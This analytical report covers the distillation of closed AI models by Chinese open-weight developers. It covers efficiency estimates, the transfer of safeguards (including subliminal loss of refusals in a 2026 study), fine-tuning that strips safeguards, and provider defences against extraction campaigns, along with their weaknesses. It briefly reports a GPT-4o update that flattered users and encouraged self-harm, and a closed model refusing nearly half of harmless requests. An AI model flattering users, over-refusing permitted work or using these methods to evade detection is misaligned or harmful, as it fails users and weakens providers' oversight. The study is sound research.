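In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered whether a company with a tenth of the leading developers' computing power could keep up with them. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer company can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other companies' ideas or training on their models' outputs. These approaches narrow the gap only to the extent that they help the poorer company more than the richer one, since a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

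Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. Scarcity pushes them to economise, and DeepSeek has produced influential methods for running and training models cheaply. But new methods require experiments, which use most of a developer's computing, and richer companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that an early-career researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also points out that reasoning models, probably the largest recent gain in efficiency, came from OpenAI.

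Developers can copy ideas quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without knowing its full design. But a company that copies an idea still has to work out the details and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can copy ideas too, and open-weight developers make this easier by publishing their methods.

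Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, helps poorer companies most, because the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation cuts the computing needed to reach a given level several-fold, but not tenfold. On that view, it makes up for much, but not all, of a poorer company's disadvantage in computing.

The disadvantage may be larger than tenfold for some companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods that began later that year. That makes OpenAI's spending about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's.

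### Evidence for a several-fold gain

Epoch AI relies partly on DeepSeek's experiment in distilling R1 into smaller Qwen models. It compared the distilled models with ordinary models that reached the same scores, and estimated how much more computing the ordinary models had needed in pre-training. The estimate depends heavily on the test. The ordinary models had needed several times as much computing to match the distilled ones on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH.

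Part of this gain came from learning to reason at length, which a model can also learn without a teacher. The same 32-billion-weight Qwen base, trained with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, came close to the distilled student on MATH, so most of the apparent saving on that benchmark comes from reasoning rather than distillation. The teacher made a much larger difference on the harder AIME and in programming, which the essay's estimate of the saving leaves out.

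DeepSeek trained the student models in this experiment only on written examples, although a note to Epoch AI's essay classes it as distillation in the strict sense. A customer of a closed model could do the same, but would have to work around hidden reasoning. In this respect, the experiment is better evidence than Epoch AI supposes.

Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which did better on several benchmarks than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. It treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the saving from training on other models' outputs, because careful data selection and other methods contributed too. Most of Olmo 3's reasoning examples came from open-weight models, which weakens the case that closed models are essential.

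The remaining evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Epoch AI infers from their speed that they have several times fewer weights than the models it believes they learned from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But casual users may not notice if the smaller model knows fewer facts. OpenAI also owns both models, so it could have trained the smaller one in ways that no outside customer can.

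Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company accounts. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its research computing on the final training of the models it releases. That share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax, to which Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges with Claude, fits the prediction, but its share falls to about 12% when a video model is excluded. Denain and Wu regard the comparison as inconclusive. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research computing on something other than final training runs, which suggests that copying has not made experiments unnecessary.

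### Converting exchanges into tokens

The number of exchanges that Anthropic reports sounds enormous, but its importance depends on how long they were. In February 2026 Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects. For the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had then reported, this gives

$$16 \text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 160 \text{ billion} \qquad 16 \text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 400 \text{ billion}$$

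The same assumption gives the following amounts for each company, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused later. The last two rows show datasets of known size.

| Source of the text | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5 to 3.8 |
| Moonshot's | 34 to 85 |
| MiniMax's | 130 to 325 |
| Alibaba's | 288 to 720 |
| Examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 | 4 |
| Olmo 3's SFT dataset | 20 |

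Lambert thinks that 150 to 400 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and that a dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be reasonable. But the range depends entirely on the assumed length of each exchange, and an exchange in programming work can be as short as a command to open a file. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February total falls to 16 billion, less than Olmo 3's dataset. The American agencies' phrase "billions of tokens", reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), could describe either total, though it would understate hundreds of billions.

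Even an exact count would be a poor measure of the effect on the student. On Lambert's own assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain almost as many tokens as the examples used to train R1's students, though he dismisses the exchanges as barely a substantive experiment. The examples for R1's students were worked solutions to carefully chosen problems. Much of what developers collect from closed models is less useful, because they use many tokens to clean or sort existing data and get only a few good ones. The Olmo team found that text from a strong teacher can even make a student worse.

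### Converting efficiency into months

A gain in efficiency can be expressed as a delay. Effective compute is a developer's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that training on a closed model's outputs cuts the effective compute needed for a given level by a factor of $m$. Without those outputs, the developer must wait until its effective compute has grown by $m$. After $t$ years it has grown by $g^t$, so

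$$g^t = m \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

There is no good current measurement of $g$, but part of it can be estimated from the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reports between K2 and K3, which came out a year apart. If a developer's methods improve at that pace and its computing power grows by a purely assumed fourfold each year, $g$ is 10. The table gives the delay in months for this and two other growth rates.

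| Gain from closed outputs ($m$) | $g=5$ | $g=10$ | $g=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

If "several-fold" means three to five, closed models' outputs would advance open-weight models by roughly four to twelve months. That is large compared with a measured lag of three to eight months. At $g=10$ and $m=3$, open-weight models that are now five months behind would be nearly eleven months behind without those outputs.

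The measured lag offers a rough check on Epoch AI's guess. At $g=10$, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' effective compute would be a year behind. The best open-weight models are only three to eight months behind, so they have made up four to nine months, equivalent to a two- to sixfold gain in effective compute. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess, but distillation need not account for all of it. Copied ideas and tuning to benchmarks would also shorten the measured lag. The tenfold gap also measures spending by particular companies, which may not match the compute used to train the best models on each side.

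The formula assumes that the gain applies to all of a model's abilities, although the experiments suggest it varies greatly between skills. It also assumes that open-weight and closed developers grow at the same rate. If the frontier grows faster, the formula should use the open-weight developer's own slower rate, which gives a longer delay.

The choice of alternative matters even more. Suppose that a closed teacher improves efficiency fourfold compared with having no teacher, and that the best open-weight teacher improves it threefold. Losing access to the closed teacher then reduces efficiency by only a factor of 4/3, which at $g=10$ is equivalent to about six weeks of progress. Most of the disagreement about distillation could arise because people who emphasise its power are usually thinking of the fourfold gain, while people who say that Chinese companies could manage without American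 models are thinking of the six-week delay.

### The dispute over distillation's share

The American agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, but they base this claim on the scale of the campaigns, not on their results. An earlier White House memorandum, from April 2026, stated that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear to on selected benchmarks. If so, distillation accounts for a larger share of the progress in benchmark scores than of the progress in ability. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memorandum's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently was, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

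American companies have described the extraction more specifically than its effect. In an essay on competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic presents disrupting distillation as one part of securing an American lead, along with tighter controls on computing power and faster adoption of AI. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But in July Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, had acknowledged that distillation could not account for K3's performance, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Both statements can be true, because a company can distil on a large scale and still get most of a model's ability from other work.

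Moonshot says K3 owes its gains to original engineering. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, denied in July that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. He credited, among other things, an algorithm for adjusting the weights that he said gets the results of 40 trillion training tokens from 20 trillion. If real, that doubling is worth 3.6 months at $g=10$, more than half as much as a threefold gain from distillation. But Huang was defending a product, and a breakthrough in pre-training doesn't rule out help from Claude in post-training. According to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and concluded that it had trained on data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5.

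Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a new field. In his natolambert post, he gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A developer could collect problems, have a closed model answer them and use the answers for a first round of SFT, but it would then need much more data, filtering and RL to reach the level of K3 or GLM-5.2. He thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up RL, because SFT used to account for more of the improvement over the base model. Published training recipes show several rounds of RL after SFT. For example, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with RL on reasoning, then on tasks that require many actions, then on general skills, according to Interconnects.

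However, the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) a model received doesn't show how much the earlier supervised fine-tuning contributed. RL can't improve a model that never succeeds at a task, so a few thousand answers from a teacher model could be decisive even if later stages used nearly all the computing. The leading companies also keep moving into new fields, so a developer that needs a teacher only to get started on each skill may keep needing one.

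If a model rarely succeeds at a task, Beren writes, its developer can sample many attempts, train on the successful ones and repeat until reinforcement learning works. This takes more computing than training on a stronger model's answers, but it doesn't require a stronger model. In his experience, the harder problems are building varied tasks and reliable checkers, which closed models' answers don't solve. He also points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire their own experts but find it cheaper to distil models, as does Zyphra, where Beren works. His argument is strongest for tasks with checkable answers and a base model that sometimes succeeds. It is weaker for long tasks, where sampling until an attempt succeeds can become very expensive.

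Xu (2026), in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, reached a similar conclusion after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. He found no Chinese equivalent of the American firms that sell expert data. Researchers at one lab had tried local suppliers and given up because the quality was poor. Xu therefore sees distillation as a quick fix for a data shortage. He thinks losing it would be "a temporary setback", because a market for expert data would develop once companies needed it.

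Xu expected the setback to be worst for independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. Soon after he published this, Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public, involving the largest campaign so far. Either Alibaba's own data couldn't replace Claude's programming answers, or Claude was the cheaper source. Xu's visits are good evidence of how people in these laboratories describe their problems, but they don't measure how much a particular model gained.

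Zhang Chi, the former ByteDance researcher, told Into Asia that the gap between Chinese laboratories and the leading American developers was widening, though he also described shortcuts that Chinese laboratories take to catch up. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Z.ai has also said the gap may be widening. If they are right, distillation isn't enough to offset the growing American advantage in computing. Distillation could still be contributing a lot, because the gap might have widened faster without it.

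### Tests from R1-Zero and ByteDance

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model. It scored within 2 points of R1 on AIME 2024, so the readable examples used at the start of R1's training can't have added much to R1's ability in mathematics. Beren cites R1-Zero as proof that such examples are helpful but unnecessary.

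R1-Zero had some indirect exposure to closed models through its base model's web data, which contained answers from OpenAI models. Those answers may have made it easier for RL to find good solutions. Microsoft later deliberately developed a model's reasoning without a teacher model, but Beren doubts that it could have removed every reasoning trace from the training text, because the web is now full of them.

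The result also depended on a very large base model and on problems whose answers a program could check. On AIME, training on R1's text improved the smaller Qwen model much more than RL alone did, so a company with a small model has much more to gain from a teacher, although the teacher in this case, R1, was open-weight. R1-Zero is also a weak test of the agencies' claim about newer models. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies involved programming and tool use over many steps, while R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, programming-contest and similar problems.

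DeepSeek's most important experiment needed no written solutions, which does not fit easily with Xu's account, since he counts DeepSeek among the independent companies that are short of data. The shortage must matter more for other skills, or for turning a model that already reasons well into a usable product.

ByteDance may show what happens when a company gives up distillation. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken it. ByteDance runs China's most-used chatbot and has plenty of user data, so a shortage of resources doesn't obviously explain why it fell behind. If the report is accurate,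 ByteDance's experience is the best evidence outside the laboratory that giving up distillation slows a company's progress.

This evidence fits the agencies' position better than Beren's, but it doesn't show that distillation is the core of anyone's progress. ByteDance remained one of China's leading developers even though its researchers were banned from distilling rivals' models. Nobody outside the company can tell how closely they obeyed the ban. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation, but that is only weak evidence that the company did without it, particularly as the ban might still have allowed researchers to distill open-weight models or train on web text that closed models had written.

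Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance's Doubao Pro performed poorly for the amount of computing used to train it, as one would expect from a company that had given up an efficient source of data. But it suspects the same of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, so poor efficiency evidently has other causes. Comparing two companies can't isolate the effect of distillation when they also differ in staff, methods, data and goals.

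### Evidence that would settle the question

Benchmark data alone can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) acknowledges this, although SCSP, the American think tank on technology and national security that published it, is concerned about distillation. The report puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025 and 9 points that November. The smallest of these gaps came well before the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported.

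A controlled experiment could measure how much closed models' outputs contribute to open-weight progress. A developer would train several copies of one strong base model with the same prompts and the same total compute. One copy would learn from a closed model's answers, another from the best open-weight model's, and a third from its own successful attempts. Every copy would then go through full RL training, because a difference after SFT might disappear later. The developer would measure any remaining difference with private tests of many skills, including long programming tasks. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of compute would show how much more the other copies needed to match the first, which is the factor $m$ in the formula. To estimate how the existence of closed models has affected open-weight progress, the developer would also need a base model trained only on text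 from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

The accused companies may already know part of the answer, since developers routinely train a model with and without a dataset to see whether the data helps. Moonshot could publish the sources of K3's post-training data and the results of training without any data from Claude. This would be more informative than another count of accounts or exchanges, but it would require Moonshot to say whether it had used Claude's answers at all.

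If American companies managed to cut off access, any change in the lag would be evidence of how much open-weight progress had depended on closed models' outputs. With $m=3$ and $g=10$, the lag should grow by nearly six months over the following model releases and then level off. With $m=1.2$, it would grow by about a month, too little to distinguish from the ordinary disagreement between benchmarks. The result would be easier to interpret if the companies that had relied most on closed models fell further behind than the rest.

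## What happens to abilities and safeguards once the weights are public

Even if American companies stopped all unauthorised collection of their models' answers, published open-weight models would keep any abilities they had already gained from those answers. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can also use it to train other models, without an account at Anthropic or OpenAI. Safeguards pass from one model to another less reliably than abilities do, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

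### Why a release can't be undone

A company that runs a closed model can change or withdraw it. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could take down its own copy but has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing copies that others have downloaded. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the order worked because customers had never held the weights.

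Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor for misuse or shut the model down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026). This permanence also benefits users. Sequoia Capital points out that if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, products built on the existing ones would keep working but gradually fall behind.

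Some developers delay publishing a model's weights, a step they can't reverse. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines offered a new model through its own service and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testers had finished (Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). A week is enough to catch serious faults but probably too short to learn how people would misuse the model.

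### Open-weight models as teachers

An open-weight model is in some ways a more convenient teacher than a closed one, because users can see its full reasoning and probabilities. Thinking Machines used text from several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, to begin post-training its first Inkling model, which has 975 billion weights and came out in July 2026. The text was used at the start of what Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls the "final training phase". The company says that this step took a small fraction of the computing and that most of the rest went to reinforcement learning (RL), in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks (Thinking Machines). The finished model scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and well above it on command-line tasks (63.8% to 51.3%). Inkling's architecture also borrows heavily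 from DeepSeek-V3's published design, but that borrowing involved no distillation.

Nvidia has used Chinese teachers much more widely. In 2025 it trained its *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. A year later, the report on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights, listed different teachers for different skills. These are some of the examples Nvidia used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

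| Skill | Teacher | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it | 3.7 million |
| Competitive programming | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 million |
| Command-line work | DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 370,000 |
| Repairing software | MiniMax-M2.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | not given |
| Difficult web searches | MiniMax-M2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | not given |
| Conversation | Z.ai's GLM-5 | not given |

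Teacher models also generated part of Nvidia's pre-training data. The data for Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model from March 2026, includes 40 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics problems (NVIDIA, 2026). That is ten times as much text as Epoch AI thinks is needed to distil R1.

If the American agencies are right that all four Chinese companies in the table distilled American models, some of Claude's ability may have reached Nvidia's models through MiniMax. Nobody has measured how much ability remains after two rounds of distillation. Each developer filters the text and adds its own RL, so the original teacher's contribution probably shrinks, but a skill the first student learned well could pass on almost intact.

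The spread continues because Nvidia publishes much of its data. One of its datasets consists of problems and worked solutions that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated. *EngGPT2* (2026) used it for training, and it makes up about 7% of the training text, counting repetitions, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Both projects call their models "sovereign", a term that usually implies independence from foreign suppliers. Neither team had to query an American model, or even run a Chinese one, to train on this text, but the dataset's terms require anyone who distributes a model trained on it to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

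Many more people adapt Chinese models directly. Sequoia Capital cites a report by the ATOM project, which found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The figure measures how many adapted models people make, not how much they are used, so a student's experiment may count as much as a commercial product. Sequoia also believes that most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products, but gives no count.

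### Filters, refusals and dispositions

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 announcement that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, but whether that is true depends on the safeguard.

Service-level filters can't pass to a student because they aren't part of the text it trains on. They are separate programs that check prompts and answers on the provider's servers and block some of them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish its own filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. Filters published with open-weight models that learned nothing from a closed one have the same weakness.

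A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, and a student model learns it from a teacher only if the training data contains refusals. A developer who collects solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and has reason to delete them, since they don't teach programming. But developers can add safety training separately. Nvidia gave Nemotron 3 Ultra about 135,000 examples of safe responses, a third of them in English and the rest in six other languages. That is less than a twentieth of the number of mathematics examples, so a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests with relatively little data.

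The leading Chinese open-weight models refuse plainly harmful requests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares several models on two safety tests. StrongREJECT contains unambiguously harmful requests, while FORTRESS contains adversarial requests about weapons and violence, along with harmless questions that resemble them. Higher scores are better in every column, and for the harmless questions a high score means the model answers them.

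| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | |
| Inkling | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.7 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8 | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.5 | 54.1 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| *Closed* | | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 82.4 | 98.1 |
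| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 65.2 | 98.0 |

On the harder test, the Chinese models score between 36% and 71%, although the agencies accuse all three of their developers of distillation. GLM-5.2 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed American model. Inkling scores 24 points higher than Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers. These differences suggest that a developer's own safety training matters more than where the rest of the training data came from. Claude Fable 5 has by far the best score on harmful requests, but it fails to answer almost half of the harmless ones.

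Thinking Machines published this comparison, and its own model leads the open-weight group on harmful requests. The table also can't show how distillation affected any model's safeguards, because that would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model not trained on a closed model's outputs.

Dispositions are general tendencies, such as flattering the user or favouring one side in politics, and a student model can learn them from text on any subject. Nvidia found that some of its teacher models' reasoning traces and answers sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It searched for keywords and text patterns to find and delete these examples, but such a search misses any tendency that doesn't show in the wording.

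### Traits that pass through harmless text

A student can also acquire a teacher's disposition from text that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the 2025 paper that named it, Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers became fonder of owls, even after the researchers had removed any references to the trait. They did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that two copies of one model share an internal structure, so training the student to imitate the teacher's text also moves its weights towards the teacher's in other respects.

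König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much a loss of safety transfers in this way. They used two chat models with 7 billion weights, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They weakened each model's tendency to refuse, in five steps of increasing strength, by altering its internal activations as it wrote. At each step, the weakened model answered harmless prompts from a set of 1,000, and they trained a copy of the original model on the answers. As a control, they trained another copy on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. They then gave every model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The table shows the percentage judged unsafe, leaving out the weakest step, which had almost no effect.

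| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues express the result as a transfer ratio, the student's loss of safety divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{original teacher}}$$

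For Qwen at the strongest setting, this ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$, so the student took on about three-fifths of the damage. Llama's students stayed almost as safe as the control until the teacher had almost stopped refusing, and then took on a quarter to a third of the damage. Llama's result at the strongest setting is less reliable, because 19% of the teacher's outputs in the safety test were incoherent.

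The experiment shows that checking a dataset for harmful content isn't enough to protect a student. It is weaker evidence that the signal is hidden, because a teacher with weakened refusals may also add fewer warnings to its answers about harmless subjects, and a student could learn to be more compliant from that. König and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations or test whether altering the teacher in an unrelated way would have done similar damage.

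Subliminal learning probably matters little when a Chinese company trains its own base model on Claude's answers, since the two models have no common origin. Claude's dispositions, good or bad, could then pass only through the visible content of those answers. The effect is more of a concern when teacher and student are adapted from the same open-weight model. So many new models are built on Qwen that teacher and student must often share a base, and one carelessly modified teacher could weaken the refusals of many students. It isn't known whether the damage accumulates when each student teaches another.

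### What distillation adds to the risk

According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any open-weight model's safeguards, whether or not its developer used distillation. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* likewise says that developers can't treat refusals as a durable protection once the weights are public. Weak refusals still matter for ordinary users, who mostly run models unmodified, but make little difference to a determined attacker.

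Distillation mainly helps such an attacker by making more capable models available sooner. If closed models' outputs bring open-weight models forward by four to twelve months, as Epoch AI's guess implies, defenders have that much less time to repair software or prepare in other ways. Stopping distillation from closed models now might recover only weeks of that time. Screening out harmful answers doesn't fully prevent the transfer of harmful capabilities. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found that open-weight models can gain these capabilities from a safeguarded model's harmless outputs.

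The risk added by distillation probably differs between fields. Open-weight models already did well on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025, before the largest reported distillation campaigns. According to Zhang, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of one of the company's leading closed models on that test, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models scored at a similar level. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so later distillation could add little on this test. Distillation could add more in cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models in long simulated attacks. The skills involved are also close to the programming and tool use that the accused companies sought from Claude.

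Thinking Machines tested what an attacker could do with Inkling by training versions of it to comply with harmful requests. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already give. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. This is a better test than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do after someone has trained it not to refuse.

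The weakness of this approach is that each new model may add little to those already available, while a long series of releases adds a great deal. If distillation has made existing open-weight models more capable, it has also raised the level of capability that the next developer can call acceptable. Some developers also don't publish a comparison with existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes DeepSeek and Alibaba for releasing open-weight models without presenting safety evaluations comparable to those for a similarly capable model a few weeks earlier.

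Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start may be a more durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the pre-training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of hazardous biology. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering worked poorly in a test on gpt-oss, and it does little to produce behaviours such as refusal. A developer who relies on it would have to filter the teacher model's outputs as carefully as the web pages, or distillation could restore the missing knowledge.

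## What developers can do to prevent or detect it

Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer of a closed model has to act before its answers become training data, or look for traces of them in finished models. It can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, hide part of each reply, alter the reply, or keep its best models from most customers. These measures can make extraction slower and more expensive, but no publicly tested defence would stop a determined company without also making the model worse for ordinary users.

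### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic does not offer Claude to customers in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These measures burden honest students, researchers and small companies, who have to prove more about themselves, and people in China who have a harmless use for the model.

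An identity check can establish who opened an account, but not who receives the model's outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", and companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. Resellers also spread requests across the cloud companies that host closed models, so a model's developer directly controls only some of the ways to access it.

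Banning accounts does little by itself, because resellers replace them. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that resellers earn money on each use, so they will keep creating accounts while the business is profitable and the legal risk is small. Stricter checks can still help by making each replacement account more expensive.

### Suspicious traffic

Once a customer has access, the provider can look for patterns in the requests. Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones) and searches for groups of accounts that behave alike. Its warning signs include huge volumes of requests in a few narrow areas, repetitive wording, and prompts that ask Claude to write out its reasoning. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately and for subscriptions with unusually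 heavy use.

A single account in a large campaign can look ordinary. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a programmer working with Claude can easily exceed. The provider therefore has to link the accounts, for example through payment details, timing or near-identical prompts.

Honest customers produce some of the same patterns. A company testing a new product may send one prompt template thousands of times, and a mathematics teacher may ask for every step of a solution. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method it lists also has benign uses. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank paper that favours government intervention, distinguishes an attack from legitimate use by the intent to extract a model's capabilities against the provider's terms. A prompt doesn't reveal the sender's intent, so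 a classifier has to infer it from behaviour.

Even an accurate classifier will flag many honest customers if extraction is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts collect training data, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 900 accounts that collect training data and 999 honest ones.

Providers have also mostly recognised these campaigns only in hindsight, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by researchers mainly at Oxford that draws on public reports. One exception was MiniMax, which Anthropic caught while it was still collecting answers. The paper still calls real-time detection across groups of requests the most promising direction for research. Such detection could also catch a company that uses a closed model only to grade its own model's attempts,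 which hiding the closed model's reasoning wouldn't prevent.

### Hidden reasoning

Summarising a closed model's reasoning does little to limit small student models that are later trained with reinforcement learning (RL). In the Oxford experiments, researchers used a weak open-weight model to reconstruct approximate reasoning from a teacher's summaries and answers. A student trained on the reconstructions did worse at first than one trained on the full reasoning traces, but RL almost eliminated the difference.

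The teacher's text only has to help the student succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning (RL) can then make those successes more frequent. In the Oxford experiments, RL usually improved a model's accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but distillation did more to raise its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Using both worked best. A defence can therefore look effective after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but fail after RL. The earlier studies of defences that the researchers reviewed all stopped testing after SFT.

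Hiding a model's reasoning also leaves useful training data in its other outputs, however good the summaries are. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and those steps are just as useful to a student model. In programming tasks, the model's edits and commands remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden. Summaries still help somewhat, because they force the student's developer to do extra processing and can stop a model from revealing passwords it has memorised.

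*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested the more drastic option of returning only the final answer, along with eight other defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts, and Jiang trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each defended set of answers. The table gives results for the strongest version of each defence. Mathematics and programming scores are percentages, conversation scores are out of 10, and the last column shows the defence's effect on the teacher's own answers.

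| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Removing the working | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |
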